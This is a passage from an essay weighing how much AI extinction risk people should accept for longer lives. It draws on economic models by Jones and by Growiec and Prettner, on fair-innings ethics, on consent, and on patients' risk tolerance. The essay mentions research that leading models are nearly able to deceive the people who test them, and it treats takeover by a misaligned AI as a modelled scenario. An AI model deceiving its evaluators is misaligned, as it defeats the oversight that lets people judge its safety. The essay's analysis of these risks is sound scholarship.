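Jones's derivation of this result depends on his assumption that utility adds up over the years, so that, apart from discounting, a second century is worth as much as the first. Bostrom's formula instead gives extra years diminishing value. It makes 200 years worth only 1.67 times as much as 100, which lowers the undiscounted break-even risk from 50 percent to 40 percent. Two people with the same γ might still choose differently when offered Bostrom's coin flip over their remaining lifespan, because γ doesn't capture this difference between them.

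Jones also gave the future much more weight by cutting the discount rate until future generations counted almost as much as the present one. If AI brings infinite consumption but no change in death rates, the break-even risk with γ = 3 falls from 2.6 percent to 0.9 percent, because extinction is now a greater loss. If AI also halves death rates, the break-even risk rises from 27 percent to 91 percent. This seems to contradict Bostrom's conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* that concern for future people favours safety. The results differ because Jones's society must adopt the AI now or never, so refusing it denies longer lives to every later generation. Bostrom was considering delay, which would deprive later generations of very little.

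### Paying to reduce a risk one would accept

Break-even risk is the highest risk a person would accept, and someone who would accept 10 percent still has reason to prefer 5 percent. A heart patient who agrees to surgery will usually also pay for a better surgeon. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer.

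Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, the price people put on small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of around $10 million or more when they set safety rules. At $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head ($85,000). If the danger arrives within ten to twenty years, people could reasonably spend 5 to 10 percent of their income every year on preventing it, provided the spending worked. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't argue that 4 percent was the right amount.

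Nobody knows how well spending on AI safety works, and Jones makes fairly pessimistic assumptions in the main case. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. Even so, the best choice in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

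Jones then ran 10 million simulations, with extinction risks between 0 and 2 percent and wide ranges for the other inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly worked. So "most cases" means about two-thirds of the runs, based on ranges that Jones assumed. His extinction risks are low compared with surveys of AI researchers, which give median estimates of 5 or 10 percent. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the best amount was at least 1 percent of GDP in 86.5 percent of runs.

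These figures count only the remaining lives of people alive today. Valued at what people ordinarily pay for safety, those lives are enough to justify the spending without counting future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending in the main case from 15.8 percent of GDP to 29.5 percent. In slides for a talk on the paper, Jones said that spending a third of one percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify.

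The economist Judith Chevalier, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, wrote in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that its central conclusion "seems incontrovertible", but pointed out that Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending. A natural reading, she suggested, is that each national government would spend on behalf of its own citizens. But safety research in one country protects people everywhere, so a government that counted only the benefit to its own citizens would spend too little.

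Jones's spending model uses γ = 2. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a person with that γ has a break-even risk of 4.9 percent, or 29 percent if AI also halves death rates. So the same person should accept a 1 percent risk of extinction if the only alternative is to give up advanced AI, but also give up almost a sixth of their income for ten years to cut that risk by a third. Neither model includes the option of waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while its risk is still falling, and to use calculations like his only once the risk has stopped falling.

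### A planner who almost always refuses

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a far more cautious conclusion. Growiec and Prettner consider a benevolent planner deciding whether humanity should develop transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such an AI to take over the most important decisions, partly because slow human decisions would hold back growth. Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without the AI and by 30 percent with it in their main case, but a misaligned AI kills everyone at once.

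With a discount rate of 3 percent and a coefficient of risk aversion of 1.5, in line with the empirical estimates Growiec and Prettner cite, the planner's break-even risk of extinction is 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts the AI only if people have at least 196 years first. If the danger keeps growing as people get richer, the planner never accepts it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a realistically risk-averse planner would avoid the technology in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts far more risk. The break-even risk rises to 45 percent, and 42 years of rapid growth are enough to make up for certain extinction.

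With a coefficient of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find a break-even risk of 0.28 percent, far below the 35 percent and 4.9 percent that Jones found for coefficients on either side of 1.5. The difference comes mainly from how Growiec and Prettner measure the value of being alive. They set utility at zero for a person with barely enough to survive, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With a coefficient of 1.5, people are then already within half a percent of the maximum possible utility, so AI can add almost nothing. This also makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, where Jones uses 6. For an average American, that is about $17 million per year of life, far more than anyone pays for safety. Using Jones's value of 6 and changing nothing else raises the break-even risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

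Growiec and Prettner also leave longer life out of their calculation. They mention that AI might reduce other dangers to humanity, compare this with Jones's halving of death rates, and accept that it would favour the gamble. If AI lowered the annual death risk by half a percentage point, and the planner counted this as Jones does, that alone would raise the break-even risk from 0.28 percent to about 17 percent.

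The near-total refusal follows from their equations, but it depends on assuming a very high value of life and leaving out the main benefit that might justify the risk. A moderate dislike of risk alone would not produce it. They advise caution about the result, because a function that describes how people spread their consumption over time may not describe how willing humanity should be to risk extinction.

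Their case for spending on safety is stronger because it holds even for a planner with logarithmic utility. That planner would accept a 45 percent risk to get the technology, but would permanently give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because an economy growing by 30 percent a year would make up for it in about seven years.

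### One risk that everybody shares

Jones, like Bostrom, counts a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people feel the two should differ, and that treating them differently could lower his break-even risks. Growiec and Prettner think humanity may be right to be more averse to a shared risk than individuals are to their own separate risks. They cite Robson and Samuelson (2010), who studied which risk attitudes evolution would favour.

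Suppose that everyone in a population leaves either one descendant or three, with equal probability. If each person's outcome is independent, the population doubles every generation and grows about a million-fold in 20 generations. If everyone in a generation has the same outcome, the population typically triples every two generations and grows about 59,000-fold in 20. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, but lineages that avoid shared gambles will usually outgrow those that take them. If the bad outcome were leaving no descendants, the population would die out the first time everyone shared it.

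This argument explains why people might have evolved to dread shared risks, but it doesn't show that they do or that they should. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the argument but doesn't include it in the planner's preferences. Growiec and Prettner suggest that any additional aversion to extinction would act like a higher discount rate, and they try several rates. But a higher discount rate can't represent an extra dread of dying together at the start. Raising the rate from 3 percent to 5 percent barely changes their 0.28 percent figure.

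Their earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, uses a formal model to derive its point about children as a hedge. In the model, a purely selfish person discounts the future equally for their own annual risk of death and for the annual risk of human extinction. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a family line of constant size, discounts only for extinction. The case for treating extinction risk differently from personal risk therefore depends on caring about someone who would outlive you.

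The extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for AI's benefits depends partly on how much worse they think extinction is than their own death. In Jones's model, a person with γ = 3 has a break-even risk of 26.5 percent if AI halves death rates. That figure would fall to about 15 percent if they thought extinction twice as bad as their own death, and to about 3.5 percent if they thought it ten times as bad. Economic models cannot determine which multiple is right.

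*The Paradox of Doom* also complicates the case for spending on safety, because people who come to believe that extinction is likely have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner see an exception when people are convinced that a particular measure would work, so advocates of safety spending may have to persuade the public both that the danger is real and that their proposals would work.

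### When a few people choose for everyone

Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, rather than a benevolent planner, will probably make the real decision. They think that these people's public appearances and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may push them to gamble anyway. Humanity could then behave as if it were much less risk-averse than the average person. In their model, the break-even risk would be 45 percent if a leader with logarithmic utility made the choice, compared with 0.28 percent for their preferred planner. The 45 percent figure depends on the assumption that leaders have such preferences.

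In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research in 2024, Jones likewise said that AI entrepreneurs may not share the average person's tolerance for risk. He also suggested that people in poorer countries might accept more risk than Americans, because extra money is worth more to them.

His formula supports this for moderate differences in income. With γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent a year, a person with the average US level of consumption should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent. The limit is 4 percent for someone with half the average consumption and 0.8 percent for someone with twice the average. The formula fails for the very poor. It implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is plainly false of the billions of people who live on less.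 It also assumes that poorer people would get their share of the growth.

The same reasoning suggests that the people who run AI companies should be unusually cautious. Even with logarithmic utility, someone who consumes more than 55 times the US average, or about $2.2 million a year, has too little to gain from getting richer to justify a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. A billionaire who wants to press ahead despite that risk must want something other than more consumption, such as a longer life or a place in history.

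## Whose interests should count for more, and who must agree

Superintelligence would launch on the same date for everyone, and on the earlier figures no date suits both a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old. Adding up expected years of life already gives old people's interests a lot of weight, because one 80-year-old would lose slightly more expected years from a 20-year wait than five 25-year-olds together would gain. But the sum doesn't account for how well off each person already is, which many ethicists think matters.

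### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch than counting everyone's benefits equally would, because it gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have the most reason to hurry.

He keeps this separate from the diminishing value of extra years. A poor person usually benefits more from $100 than a rich person does. Even if the rich person has run out of cash, needs a taxi and would benefit just as much, a prioritarian would still rather give the money to the poor person. In the same way, an extra year may do more good in a short life than in a long one, and the person with the short life may also have a stronger claim to it.

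Bostrom argues that people in poor countries can expect to die sooner than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The age difference narrows the gap in average remaining years but does not close it, so their younger age is not a reason to expect people in poor countries to prefer a later launch.

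The argument is weaker if the poor would not share in the gains. One commenter on LessWrong feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else permanently. Another replied that there would be no economic reason to keep people in servitude once machines do everything better, but conceded that this does not rule out cruelty. If rejuvenation would reach the poor decades late, or never, their poverty is a weak reason to hurry, because a failed launch would kill them at the same time as everyone else.

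### Is an 80-year-old worse off than a 25-year-old?

An 80-year-old has only about nine years left but has already lived 80. Bostrom considers four ways to take length of life into account when deciding who is worse off.

| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch date, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
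| A longer life in total | People who will die youngest | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching a "full cup" of about 70 years | People who may not reach 70 | Much later |

Bostrom rejects counting years already lived when deciding whose claim is stronger. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and there is one dose of a therapy that would let whoever gets it live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less. He thinks their claims are equal or, if not, that the 20-year-old's may be stronger.

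The example works because whichever patient misses out dies at 30. A failed launch, by contrast, would kill the 25-year-old at 25 and the 80-year-old at 80. If both patients would die tonight without the dose, and either would gain 20 years from it, many people would favour the 10-year-old. So the example shows that years already lived may not matter in themselves, but it doesn't settle whether dying at 25 is worse than dying at 80.

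Bostrom finds total length of life more plausible. He suggests that in wealthy countries people around 80 have the shortest expected total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already outlived almost everyone. Projections from the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, suggest that the differences are small. It expects boys born in 2023 to live to 86.7 on average and girls to 90. Its figures for people aged 65 in 2024 imply average ages at death of 85 for men and nearly 88 for women, about two years less. An 80-year-old American with nine years left can expect to reach 89, so the low point probably comes well before 80. The US figures used earlier assume no further medical progress, and they reverse the order, with total lives of 80 years for the 25-year-old, 81 for the 50-year-old and 89 for the 80-year-old. Because the differences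 are small in the British projections and the order depends on medical progress, total length of life is a weak reason for hurrying.

Giving priority to the worse off would matter more if medicine were about to extend life greatly without superintelligence. People who died just before the breakthrough would be much less fortunate than those who lived to see it, and Bostrom says that giving them priority would favour an earlier launch. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) proposes measuring their loss by multiplying the years that life extension would give by the chance of getting it. Someone who dies with a 20 percent chance of 100 extra years loses 20 years on top of the rest of a normal lifespan. But by the same measure, a failed launch would be worse for the young. If a 25-year-old had a 50 percent chance of getting those 100 years from ordinary medicine, and an 80-year-old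 had a 5 percent chance, the failure would take 50 additional years from the 25-year-old and five from the 80-year-old.

### The full cup and the fair innings

On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. This would remove most of the reason to gamble on a launch. About one in five 25-year-old Americans dies before 70. A 25-year-old who cared only about reaching that age should refuse any launch with a catastrophe risk above roughly 18 percent, even if the alternative was never to launch. An 80-year-old would have almost nothing at stake.

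Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, pain and loneliness. If superintelligence restored people's health and kept their friends alive, he sees no reason why life should lose its value after 70 years. Even now, many old people in poor health want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

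That is a good reply to the full cup, but it does not answer the older "fair innings" argument, which gives everyone an equal claim to reach a threshold such as 70 and treats further years as a bonus that may have to give way. In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) set it against an argument that age should not matter at all, because everyone who wants to live values the rest of their life, however short. On that view, if fire traps a class of students, rescuers should not save the youngest first. Yet it also seems unfair for someone who has had a long and happy life to survive at the expense of someone who has not.

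Harris saw that the threshold is hard to defend. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old for dialysis can argue that the older patient has already had a fairer innings, and a younger person can make the same argument at any age. He thought the principle might still work if it applied only when one person was clearly near old age and the other clearly was not. Even then, it was a "counsel of despair" for cases where not everyone who wanted to live could be saved.

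The health economist Alan Williams turned the fair innings idea into a system of weights. In *Intergenerational Equity*, Williams (1997) described people who outlive a normal span of healthy life as "living on borrowed time", and concluded that fairness requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency does. *QALYs and ageism* (Tsuchiya, 2000) explains that health gains count for more when they go to people whose expected lifetime health falls short of the fair innings, and for less when they go to people who will exceed it. Because expected lifetime health rises as a person survives, the weights fall with age. Williams applied this to himself, calling for "self-restraint by us elderly" (quoted in *One and done?*, a paper on repeated access to scarce treatments).

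None of this implies that an 80-year-old's future years would be worthless, and Harris says it is always a misfortune to die when one wants to go on living. His point is that the 80-year-old has already had a long life, which the 25-year-old might never get, and rejuvenation would not change that. Bostrom discusses the fair innings only in a footnote, where he says it would presumably be longer if people normally lived to 500. Harris allowed that the age at which death counts as premature may rise as medicine improves. After a successful launch, then, an 80-year-old might have as strong a claim as a 25-year-old. But people have to choose the launch date beforehand, while 80 years is still a long life.

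One crude way to apply the fair innings argument to AI is to count only deaths before 70. About 7.7 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive are under 70, so each percentage point of catastrophe risk means 77 million expected early deaths. Ordinary causes kill roughly 30 million people under 70 each year. Reducing the risk by one point would therefore justify about two and a half years of delay, compared with sixteen months when every death counts equally. There is still a case for speed, because about half of the people who die during a delay would also be under 70.

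Prioritarians can therefore disagree about whom their principle favours. Greg Bognar has used prioritarianism to defend the fair innings view, which favours the young. In *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims* (2016), Davies considers this among the strongest arguments for rationing by age, but incomplete, because fairness may also depend on how people are doing at a particular time. An 80-year-old who is in pain now may still have a claim to help, even after a good youth. In *Healthcare Priorities* (2023), Davies argues that old people's lives have varied too much, partly through injustice, for fairness to justify giving all of them low priority. He sees a better case for giving priority to children, since those who die in childhood are always among the worst off. A failed launch would kill every child alive, though nearly five million children under five also die each year from ordinary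 causes.

The fair innings principle has considerable public support. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives*, a review of criteria for setting health priorities, reports that people's answers to hypothetical choices fit it better than rival principles. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* describes a Swedish study in which people would, on average, sacrifice 35 seventy-year-olds to save one thirty-year-old. Professional bodies are more divided. According to *Systemising triage*, a comparison of pandemic guidelines, the intensive care society of Australia and New Zealand preferred younger patients when clinical priority was similar, while Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected this preference.

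One common defence of age-based rationing does not work for AI. The philosopher Norman Daniels, as Tsuchiya summarises him, treats rationing as a plan for a single life, in which each person gets more care when young and less when old. If the rule stays the same for long enough, everyone both gains and loses by it. Superintelligence would arrive only once, so each person would face the launch at only one age.

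### Grandparents and grandchildren

Bostrom expects love for grandchildren and love for grandparents to be "roughly a wash", but they may not cancel out, because the old have more at stake in the timing. On the earlier figures, an 80-year-old and her 25-year-old granddaughter have about 2,240 expected years between them with an immediate launch and about 1,380 with a 20-year wait. If each cares about the other's life as much as her own, both should prefer the immediate launch, and only the granddaughter has to change her mind. With two 25-year-old grandchildren, the best launch date for the family is about two years away, and with six, even a 20-year wait is better than launching now.

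But this sum treats the deaths as unrelated, although a failed launch would kill grandmother and granddaughter together. If the grandmother dies while waiting, her granddaughter lives on, which would greatly comfort many grandparents. Suppose both care most that at least one of them survives. Launching now gives an 80 percent chance of that. After a 20-year wait the chance is about 94 percent, because the catastrophe risk has fallen to 2.4 percent and the granddaughter will probably still be alive. Both generations share this concern, so it does not cancel out. Love for particular relatives can favour hurrying, while wanting the family to continue favours waiting, and the two need not balance.

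### Should only the living count?

Many people also want humanity to continue, and the person-affecting premise leaves that out. One critic on LessWrong said Bostrom's paper therefore misdescribes what existing people want, and compared its standpoint to a sociopath's who would kill anyone to reach a goal. The comparison was unfair to the person-affecting view, which many altruists hold because they think it matters to help people but not to create extra happy ones.

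Bostrom replied that voters and governments already act mainly for the living. He said they spend much less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on amenities for people alive now, and they leave large debts to later generations. He added that they don't care much even about living people in other countries. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years.

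Public budgets support Bostrom's claim that people give future generations little weight, but they don't show that people give them no weight. A moderate concern for humanity's survival could change some people's preferred date. For the 80-year-old in the earlier example, waiting a year gains 2 points from added safety but loses 4. If humanity's survival mattered to them as much as their own 1,400 years, the safety gain would count double, and they would be roughly indifferent to waiting.

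Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that society should focus on the living. He points out that people rarely base other decisions on speculation about the distant future. Nobody would enter a catastrophic war because of a calculation that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years, and experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years. He thinks a theory that counts 10²³ possible future people gives almost no weight to the eight billion now alive, and he calls that ghastly.

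Barnett also argues that an AI catastrophe would differ from an asteroid that left the planet lifeless, because AI systems able to destroy humanity would probably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps spread through space. In his view, humanity's end would still be a disaster for the eight billion people killed, but arguments based on astronomical numbers of future lives would no longer apply. He adds that an AI that could kill everyone with advanced nanotechnology could also use that technology to cure ageing, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should take the benefits seriously too.

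He would accept a year's delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point, during which he says nearly a billion people would die. At current death rates the number is closer to 620 million, but his answer would be the same. He doubts that a real pause would achieve even one point. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found, and he thinks AI models are improving in the same way. He also doesn't expect narrow medical AI to deliver the cures alone, because medicine depends on the wider economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners without an industry able to liquefy helium on a large scale. A pause would also require governments to coerce people, and he favours a presumption of liberty.

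This is a serious case, and his two examples fit the rule of sixteen months per percentage point. His argument about AI successors is less persuasive to anyone who doubts that they would be conscious, or who wants humanity in particular to survive. The history of technology is also a poor guide to this danger. Engineers could learn from aeroplane crashes because the rest of humanity survived them, which would not be true of an AI launch that killed everyone. Wide use of today's models may make them safer without showing that much stronger ones will be safe. Haggstrom, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), cites research suggesting that leading models are close to being able to deceive the people who test them.

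Haggstrom also calls arguments about the far future an impractical detour, given that AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. So he and Barnett disagree mainly about how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. By the sixteen-month rule, a year's delay prevents more deaths among people now alive than it causes if it cuts catastrophe risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. Haggstrom puts the current risk well into double digits, and cutting even a 10 percent risk by a tenth, or one point, would be enough. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly change it, and he admits that his case depends largely on this.

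### Killing 97 percent of people

Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's now-or-never model treats two deals as equal. In one, a launch has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. In the other, the launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The commenter argued that the second deal is plainly horrible and that the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. If a fair lottery chose the survivors in the second deal, each person would have the same odds in both, but the second would always leave about 246 million people alive.

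In reply, Bostrom said that killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equal. He also noted that the lottery produces radically unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone started with the same chance. These differences weaken the commenter's argument, because part of what makes the lottery horrible is that it deliberately kills some people for the benefit of others. Nobody intends the deaths in a failed launch, and nobody gains from them.

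Still, "allowing technology to progress" describes a bystander better than a company that decides to launch. Knowingly exposing people to a high risk of death is a grave wrong even if one hopes they will survive, and at 97 percent it is close to killing them. The commenter noted that the problem also affects Bostrom's more realistic models. If catastrophe risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. Few people would agree to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer. They might be more willing to take a one-in-three gamble that included themselves, but only if they were asked for their consent.

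### Who has to agree

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. His 2025 paper begins with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

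Informed consent, as used in medicine, is hard to apply to a whole population. If everyone had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project. Without a veto, some people would bear risks they had not agreed to, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Haggstrom therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says that nothing like this exists. Opinion polls are the nearest substitute, but they do not establish informed consent.

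Voters would also need to know how much risk they were accepting in total. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate an extinction risk of up to 2 percent from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Haggstrom warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

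People who died during a delay would not have consented to it either, and some of them would gladly have taken the gamble. Barnett says that if he died because someone stopped a cancer cure from being developed, that person would have harmed him, just as if they had held a gun to his surgeon's head. A commenter answered that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure does not harm the patients it would have saved, but a factory that gives people cancer does harm them.

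A government that bans AI development is more like the gunman than the retired scientist, so Barnett is right that it needs a strong justification. But the surgeon in his example endangers only the patient. If the operation had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone in the hospital, the other patients could reasonably stop it without the patient's consent. Similarly, a dying person who wants superintelligence now can accept the risk for themselves but not for everyone else. They will probably die during the wait, though, and that should count heavily when others decide how long to wait.

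Haggstrom calls it paternalism to skip a vote on the grounds that people would support an early launch if they understood their own interests, and he rejects this when the gamble could kill everyone. He expects most people to find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. A commenter on Bostrom's paper likewise thought that many people, religious or not, would find biological immortality repellent. Studies of people's choices can partly test these guesses.

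Majority rule would not protect everyone. The people who will die in any given year make up less than 1 percent of the population, so the rest can always outvote them. Children make up about a quarter of humanity and have the most years of ordinary life to lose, but they cannot vote. A majority that chooses delay can reverse its decision a year later, though too late for those who have died in the meantime, but no majority can reverse a failed launch.

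Requiring separate majorities among the young and the old would protect each group from the other, but beyond the first few months of a pause, the two groups might never agree on a date.

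## What risks people accept for a longer or healthier life

According to the timing models, an 80-year-old or a dying patient should accept far more risk for a cure than a healthy 25-year-old. Health researchers have asked patients about similar trades for decades, but with a drug or an operation rather than superintelligence. Their results only partly support the models. Some seriously ill people will take large risks, but age does little to predict how much risk people accept, and many refuse to gamble at all.

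### Two ways of asking

The standard gamble closely resembles Bostrom's operation. A researcher asks a patient to imagine spending the rest of their life in a particular state of poor health, then offers a hypothetical treatment that would either restore them to full health or kill them at once. The aim is to find the highest risk of death the patient would accept. In the version that *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* describes, the interviewer starts with a low risk of death and raises it until the patient would rather go without the treatment. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent risk values that state of health at 0.9, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death.

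The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The patient chooses between a fixed period in their present health and a shorter one in excellent health. Someone who would give up one year in ten for excellent health also scores 0.9. Pallimed's *Changing treatment preferences in CHF* (2009) describes a study in which a nurse first asked heart failure patients to choose between two years in their current state and a single day in excellent health.

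The two methods would give the same score for a person who cared only about their expected number of healthy years. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* explains that answers to the gamble also reflect a person's attitude to risk, while answers to the time trade-off also reflect how much they care about distant years. Many people in fairly good health refuse to give up any time, perhaps because even a hypothetical year seems too precious to trade for a small improvement.

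The format of the question also affects the answers. In *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, patients chose the highest risk they would accept from a list that rose in steps of 5 percentage points and used the word "failure" for death. A patient willing to accept a 2 percent risk could not report it.

### Old patients hold on to their time

Bostrom cites *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998), which found that more than two-thirds of patients would give up at most one month of a year for excellent health. Only 31 percent of the patients rated their current quality of life as excellent or very good. *Health values of the seriously ill*, by the SUPPORT investigators, used the same method with patients who, as a group, had about a 50 percent chance of dying within six months.

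| Patients | Average time given up, out of a year | Would give up nothing | Would swap the year for two healthy weeks or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 414 hospital patients aged 80 and over | 2.3 months | 41% | 6% |
| 1,438 seriously ill hospital patients | 3.2 months | 35% | 9% |

The seriously ill would give up about four weeks more on average, which is a small difference for people so close to death. Large sacrifices were also unusual, which the averages don't show. The median seriously ill patient would give up only one month.

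If patients treated risk and time alike, giving up one month in twelve for excellent health would correspond to accepting an 8 percent risk of death for it. The average 80-year-old in the first study would accept 19 percent. Both figures are far below the break-even risks of 76 to 99 percent that the now-or-never model gives for an 80-year-old, because almost all of the benefit in the model comes from extra years, and these patients could gain only better health. Someone who will not give up a month of life has more to lose from a failed AI launch than their poor health might suggest, but they might also want the extra years very much. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* reviews research at five centres, which found that people who put a high value on prolonging life gave up fewer years.

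Tsevat told the Los Angeles Times, in *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, that the patients were between 80 and 98 and that their answers did not correlate with age within that range. Depressed patients were somewhat more willing to give up time. Tsevat suspected that people adapt to illnesses they would once have thought unbearable. His team had earlier questioned people with HIV or AIDS, whose answers stayed stable even as the disease progressed. If he is right, healthy people who imagine being 85 and ill will overestimate how willing they would be to take risks to escape that condition.

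Comparisons across adult life are no clearer. Alabbad, Cochrane and Mitchell (2025), in *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, reviewed 28 studies in which members of the public valued descriptions of ill health. In 13, older people gave the illnesses lower values, meaning they would sacrifice more to avoid them. Eight studies found the opposite and seven found no consistent relationship. Seven of the 13 drew at least partly on the same British dataset, so they are not independent evidence. One analysis of that dataset put a 70-year-old's valuations about 0.075 below a 45-year-old's, which amounts to giving up less than one extra month per year of life. In a Dutch study with separate groups in their early twenties, late forties and early sixties, age explained 0.2 percent of the variation.

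### How much risk a cure is worth

Patients who face a real choice about a dangerous cure are closer to the situation in the models. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, causes severe pain and can damage organs. A transplant of blood-forming cells can cure it, but it can also kill the patient or leave them with graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's cells attack the patient's body. *Hematopoietic Cell Transplantation for Sickle Cell Disease* reports that a quarter of patients and caregivers would accept no risk of either outcome. Among parents of a child with the disease, 72 percent would accept at least a 5 percent risk of death.

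Severity matters to some of these families. In interviews for *Assessment of Patient and Caregiver Attitudes and Approaches to Decision-Making*, several called a transplant a last resort, to consider only if complications increased or the pain became very bad. Others ruled it out because a patient could die from it, and people who knew of someone with a bad outcome typically opposed it. The last-resort view fits the models better than the time trade-off studies do, though it looks more like a threshold than a smooth rise in risk tolerance as health declines.

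Attitudes also differ a lot between diseases. *Different diseases, different needs* asked people with inherited metabolic disorders about gene therapy. When the risk was mild side effects, 80 percent of respondents with type 1 Gaucher disease always preferred their current treatment, while 71 percent of men with Fabry disease always preferred gene therapy. The 71 percent figure is very rough because only 17 men with Fabry disease answered.

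Some people say they would accept a high risk of death to be cured of a disease, even when they are not close to dying. In *What Risk of Death Would People Take to be Cured of HIV*, Hammitt, Murray and colleagues (2019) found a median acceptable risk of 10 percent, and a quarter of respondents would accept 50 percent or more. Fridman, Freedberg and colleagues (2024) report in a follow-up that all 200 respondents were stable on antiretroviral drugs, and note that people whose drugs keep the virus undetectable have a near-normal life expectancy. Taken literally, accepting a 50 percent risk means valuing life with well-controlled HIV at most half as much as life without it.

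The answers only partly fit the models. People who expected long-term side effects from their drugs accepted more risk, as a model would predict. But willingness to risk death was not associated with how much people thought a cure would improve their health, even though that should matter most. Richer and employed respondents also accepted more risk, whereas Bostrom expects people with harder lives to accept more. Some respondents may have given a high number to express how much they wanted to be rid of HIV, without meaning that they would take a drug that killed half the patients who took it.

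In the timing model, a dying patient should accept a 98 percent risk if cures are instant. *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)* asked people to imagine having less than six months to live. About 71 percent of HIV-positive respondents and 41 percent of HIV-negative ones said they would join a study of a treatment that was probably high-risk if it helped find a cure for HIV. A cure would not benefit the HIV-negative respondents themselves, so much of this willingness must be altruism. A dying person who would take a risk to help strangers might also hesitate to impose a risk on them.

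Members of the public are less willing to try treatments that are unlikely to work than the model assumes. *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment* surveyed about a thousand people on what chance of survival they would need before having such treatment while critically ill. Around 29 percent would accept a chance of one in three or less, but 34 percent wanted at least two in three. Someone who would otherwise certainly die, and who cared only about surviving, should accept any chance. Many people presumably also fear a painful death in intensive care, or survival with a severe disability.

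### Does death matter less as one gets older?

An 80-year-old who dies tomorrow loses fewer ordinary years than a 25-year-old does, so the models imply that people should care less about an immediate risk of death as they age. But people could instead care more, because their few remaining years may become more precious.

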